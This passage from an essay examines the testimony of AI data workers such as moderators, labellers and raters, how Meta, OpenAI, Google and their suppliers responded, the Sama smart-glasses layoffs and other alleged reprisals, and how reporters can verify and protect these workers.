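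Outsiders can check some of this testimony with arithmetic. In *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), an IHRB article by an Equidem investigator, a Colombian moderator says that a normal shift meant 700 to 1,000 cases at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes. The moderator may have meant only the time spent looking at each case, or may have had other duties. The supplier controls the records that could settle this.

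The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* summarises the companies' replies. Meta said it requires suppliers to provide round-the-clock on-site support from trained practitioners. Remotasks pointed to a 24-hour anonymous hotline and continuing improvements. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. ByteDance did not respond. None of the summarised replies addresses the NDAs.

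OpenAI's finding deserves some weight, but an investigation like this is difficult when the witnesses use pseudonyms and work for another company. OpenAI could review a supplier's policies and interview its managers without finding the people who had complained. Workers may also not know about a hotline, or not trust it. One Kenyan data labeller told Equidem that workers could raise disputes only with the supervisor, "which has not been effective".

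### Workers as researchers

The Data Workers' Inquiry tries to reduce workers' dependence on outside interviewers. Milagros Miceli, who leads it, insisted on paying the workers as researchers rather than treating them as participants. The project also invited them to name the companies they worked for, which Miceli recalls made the project hard to fund.

Several contributors have published under their own names. One, Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, is a former content moderator and registered clinical psychologist who designed a mental health programme for data workers. People like Malgwi know which questions to ask and may gain colleagues' trust more easily. They may also share their colleagues' grievances, and workers without complaints have less reason to spend months studying the industry.

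Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026) covers eleven people and changes the names of the moderators it interviewed "for safety reasons". The report predates TikTok's mass layoffs of trust and safety workers in August 2025, so some interviewees may since have lost the jobs this precaution was meant to protect.

### Meta's smart glasses

In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published an investigation with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa. They interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at various levels, some of whom labelled footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret what the glasses record. The workers described seeing bank details and people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. According to Business Standard (2026), they also said Sama banned personal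 devices in the office to prevent leaks.

Their accounts had an unusually large effect. Britain's data protection regulator asked Meta for information, Kenya's regulator opened an investigation, and an American law firm sued Meta on behalf of consumers.

After Meta cancelled its contract with Sama, Sama issued redundancy notices on 16 April to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom had worked on the Meta project. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that the workers had six days' notice. Sama said it was following Kenyan law on redundancies and would offer counselling, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026).

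Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, but did not specify which ones. Sama disputed this and said Meta had never told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, said the standards were "standards of secrecy" and that Meta was retaliating. Meta did not respond to that accusation. Wambalo had spoken to workers on the project, but is also a petitioner in a case over Sama's earlier moderation work for Meta, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

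Meta ended the contract within two months of the story, which supports Wambalo's explanation. But Meta had other reasons to leave. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) suggests that it may have wanted to distance itself from the place where the alleged privacy breaches happened. News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless* notes that Kenya's Court of Appeal had also just ruled that former moderators could sue Meta there. Meta may have punished the workers for talking, reacted to what they revealed, or done some of both. The Next Web writes that they lost their jobs for talking, but the public evidence can't establish that. Internal messages about when and why Meta decided to end the contract would be much better evidence.

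Whatever Meta's motive, anonymity did not protect the people who spoke. A client can cancel a whole contract without knowing who talked, whereas an employer who wants to punish one engineer has to identify them first. Even if everyone the newspapers interviewed was among the 1,108 workers who lost their jobs, about 97% of those workers had not been interviewed. Data workers who consider talking to a reporter may now worry about the wages of hundreds of colleagues as well as their own.

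In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors. Former workers may now find it harder to obtain Sama's records or collect damages from it. OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement promises by writing to them, but it is unclear who could release Sama's former workers from their NDAs.

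### Other reprisals and alleged reprisals

Sama faced accusations of retaliation long before the smart glasses story. A group of 185 former Facebook moderators is suing Sama and Meta, alleging that they were illegally dismissed and then blacklisted by other contractors. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a separate case in which a worker code-named MAE accuses both companies of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who did not comply. A code name hides a worker's identity from newspaper readers, but companies being sued will often have to know who is making the claim.

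Google's raters have had similar disputes in the United States. Google outsources much of the evaluating and rewriting of its Gemini chatbot's answers to GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi, and to other suppliers. In April 2025 GlobalLogic workers released a letter demanding fairer pay and job security. One worker, Rachael Sawyer, spoke to The Nation (2025) by name, and GlobalLogic declined to comment.

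That August, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in at least two rounds of layoffs. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* drew on workers' accounts of the dispute. The timing is suspicious, but the layoffs could also have happened because the client needed fewer raters. It would help to know whether workers who had signed the letter or complained were more likely to lose their jobs than colleagues doing the same work who had not.

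Google had ended an earlier contract, with the supplier Appen, in 2024. About a year earlier, American workers on that project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaining and organising. Google said it was moving the work to new suppliers to be more efficient. That may be true, but raters who see their contract end after a successful campaign could reasonably conclude that they might lose their jobs if they campaigned again. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue, so Appen also had good reason to avoid upsetting Google.

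Silva notes that Google and Meta, when sued by data workers, have argued that the supplier is the employer. A worker who suspects retaliation may therefore have to show that the client caused a decision the supplier announced. Only some whistleblower laws cover contractors.

### What data workers can and cannot see

Data workers know some things that an AI company's engineers may never learn. A rater can describe which answers raters are told to reward and how many minutes they get to check a medical claim. A labeller can describe what the training material contains. Meta's terms mentioned that people might review some material, but the Sama workers showed what that review involved.

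Raters see much less of what happens after they submit their ratings. If a rater marks a dangerous answer as unacceptable and later finds the chatbot giving it again, Google may have ignored the rating, used it in a later model, or given more weight to another supplier's ratings. The Nation cites an estimate, by someone who worked with the GlobalLogic raters, that Google may use up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. A rater at one contractor would not know how raters at the others had rated the same answer, and would not normally see the results of safety tests or the discussion about whether to release a model.

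Workers may also misjudge what they do see. One Sama worker said of people filmed in the bathroom, "I don't think they know", because otherwise they would not be recording. That is a sensible guess, but the worker saw only the footage and could not tell from it what the owner of the glasses had agreed to or understood. The worker can reliably describe what the video contained, but to establish whether the person had consented, an investigator would need Meta's records and probably the person's own account.

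### Protecting and verifying a data worker

Data workers' anonymity is hard to protect because their work leaves detailed records. Software assigns and times their tasks, so a supplier can often look up who handled a particular item. If a worker tells a reporter about a video of a man dropping his passport in a hotel bath, and only three people labelled that video, the supplier can narrow the source to those three. The reporter could protect the worker by writing only "private footage from hotel rooms".

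Grace's work on the model is also harder to verify. *We Will Not Be Divided* accepted a work email address or an employment document from staff at Google and OpenAI, but Grace has neither from the AI company. Her payslip names the supplier, and a supplier with several clients could have assigned her to any of their projects. A screenshot of her task might show more, but taking one could breach her NDA, and she may have to leave her phone outside.

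AlgorithmWatch distributed a confidential survey in Kenya through encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups, a sensible way to reach people who would not answer at work. One respondent said, "I can be fired any time of the day." AlgorithmWatch does not say how many people replied, and members of such groups may be more dissatisfied than other workers.

Reporters can do better by interviewing people who do not know each other and asking each to describe the same instructions. If five strangers from two offices recall the same odd rule about labeling a mirror, they have probably worked on the same project, though this still may not reveal the client. Silva wants AI companies to disclose which suppliers they use and on what terms, which would let a reporter match a worker's payslip to a short list of possible clients.
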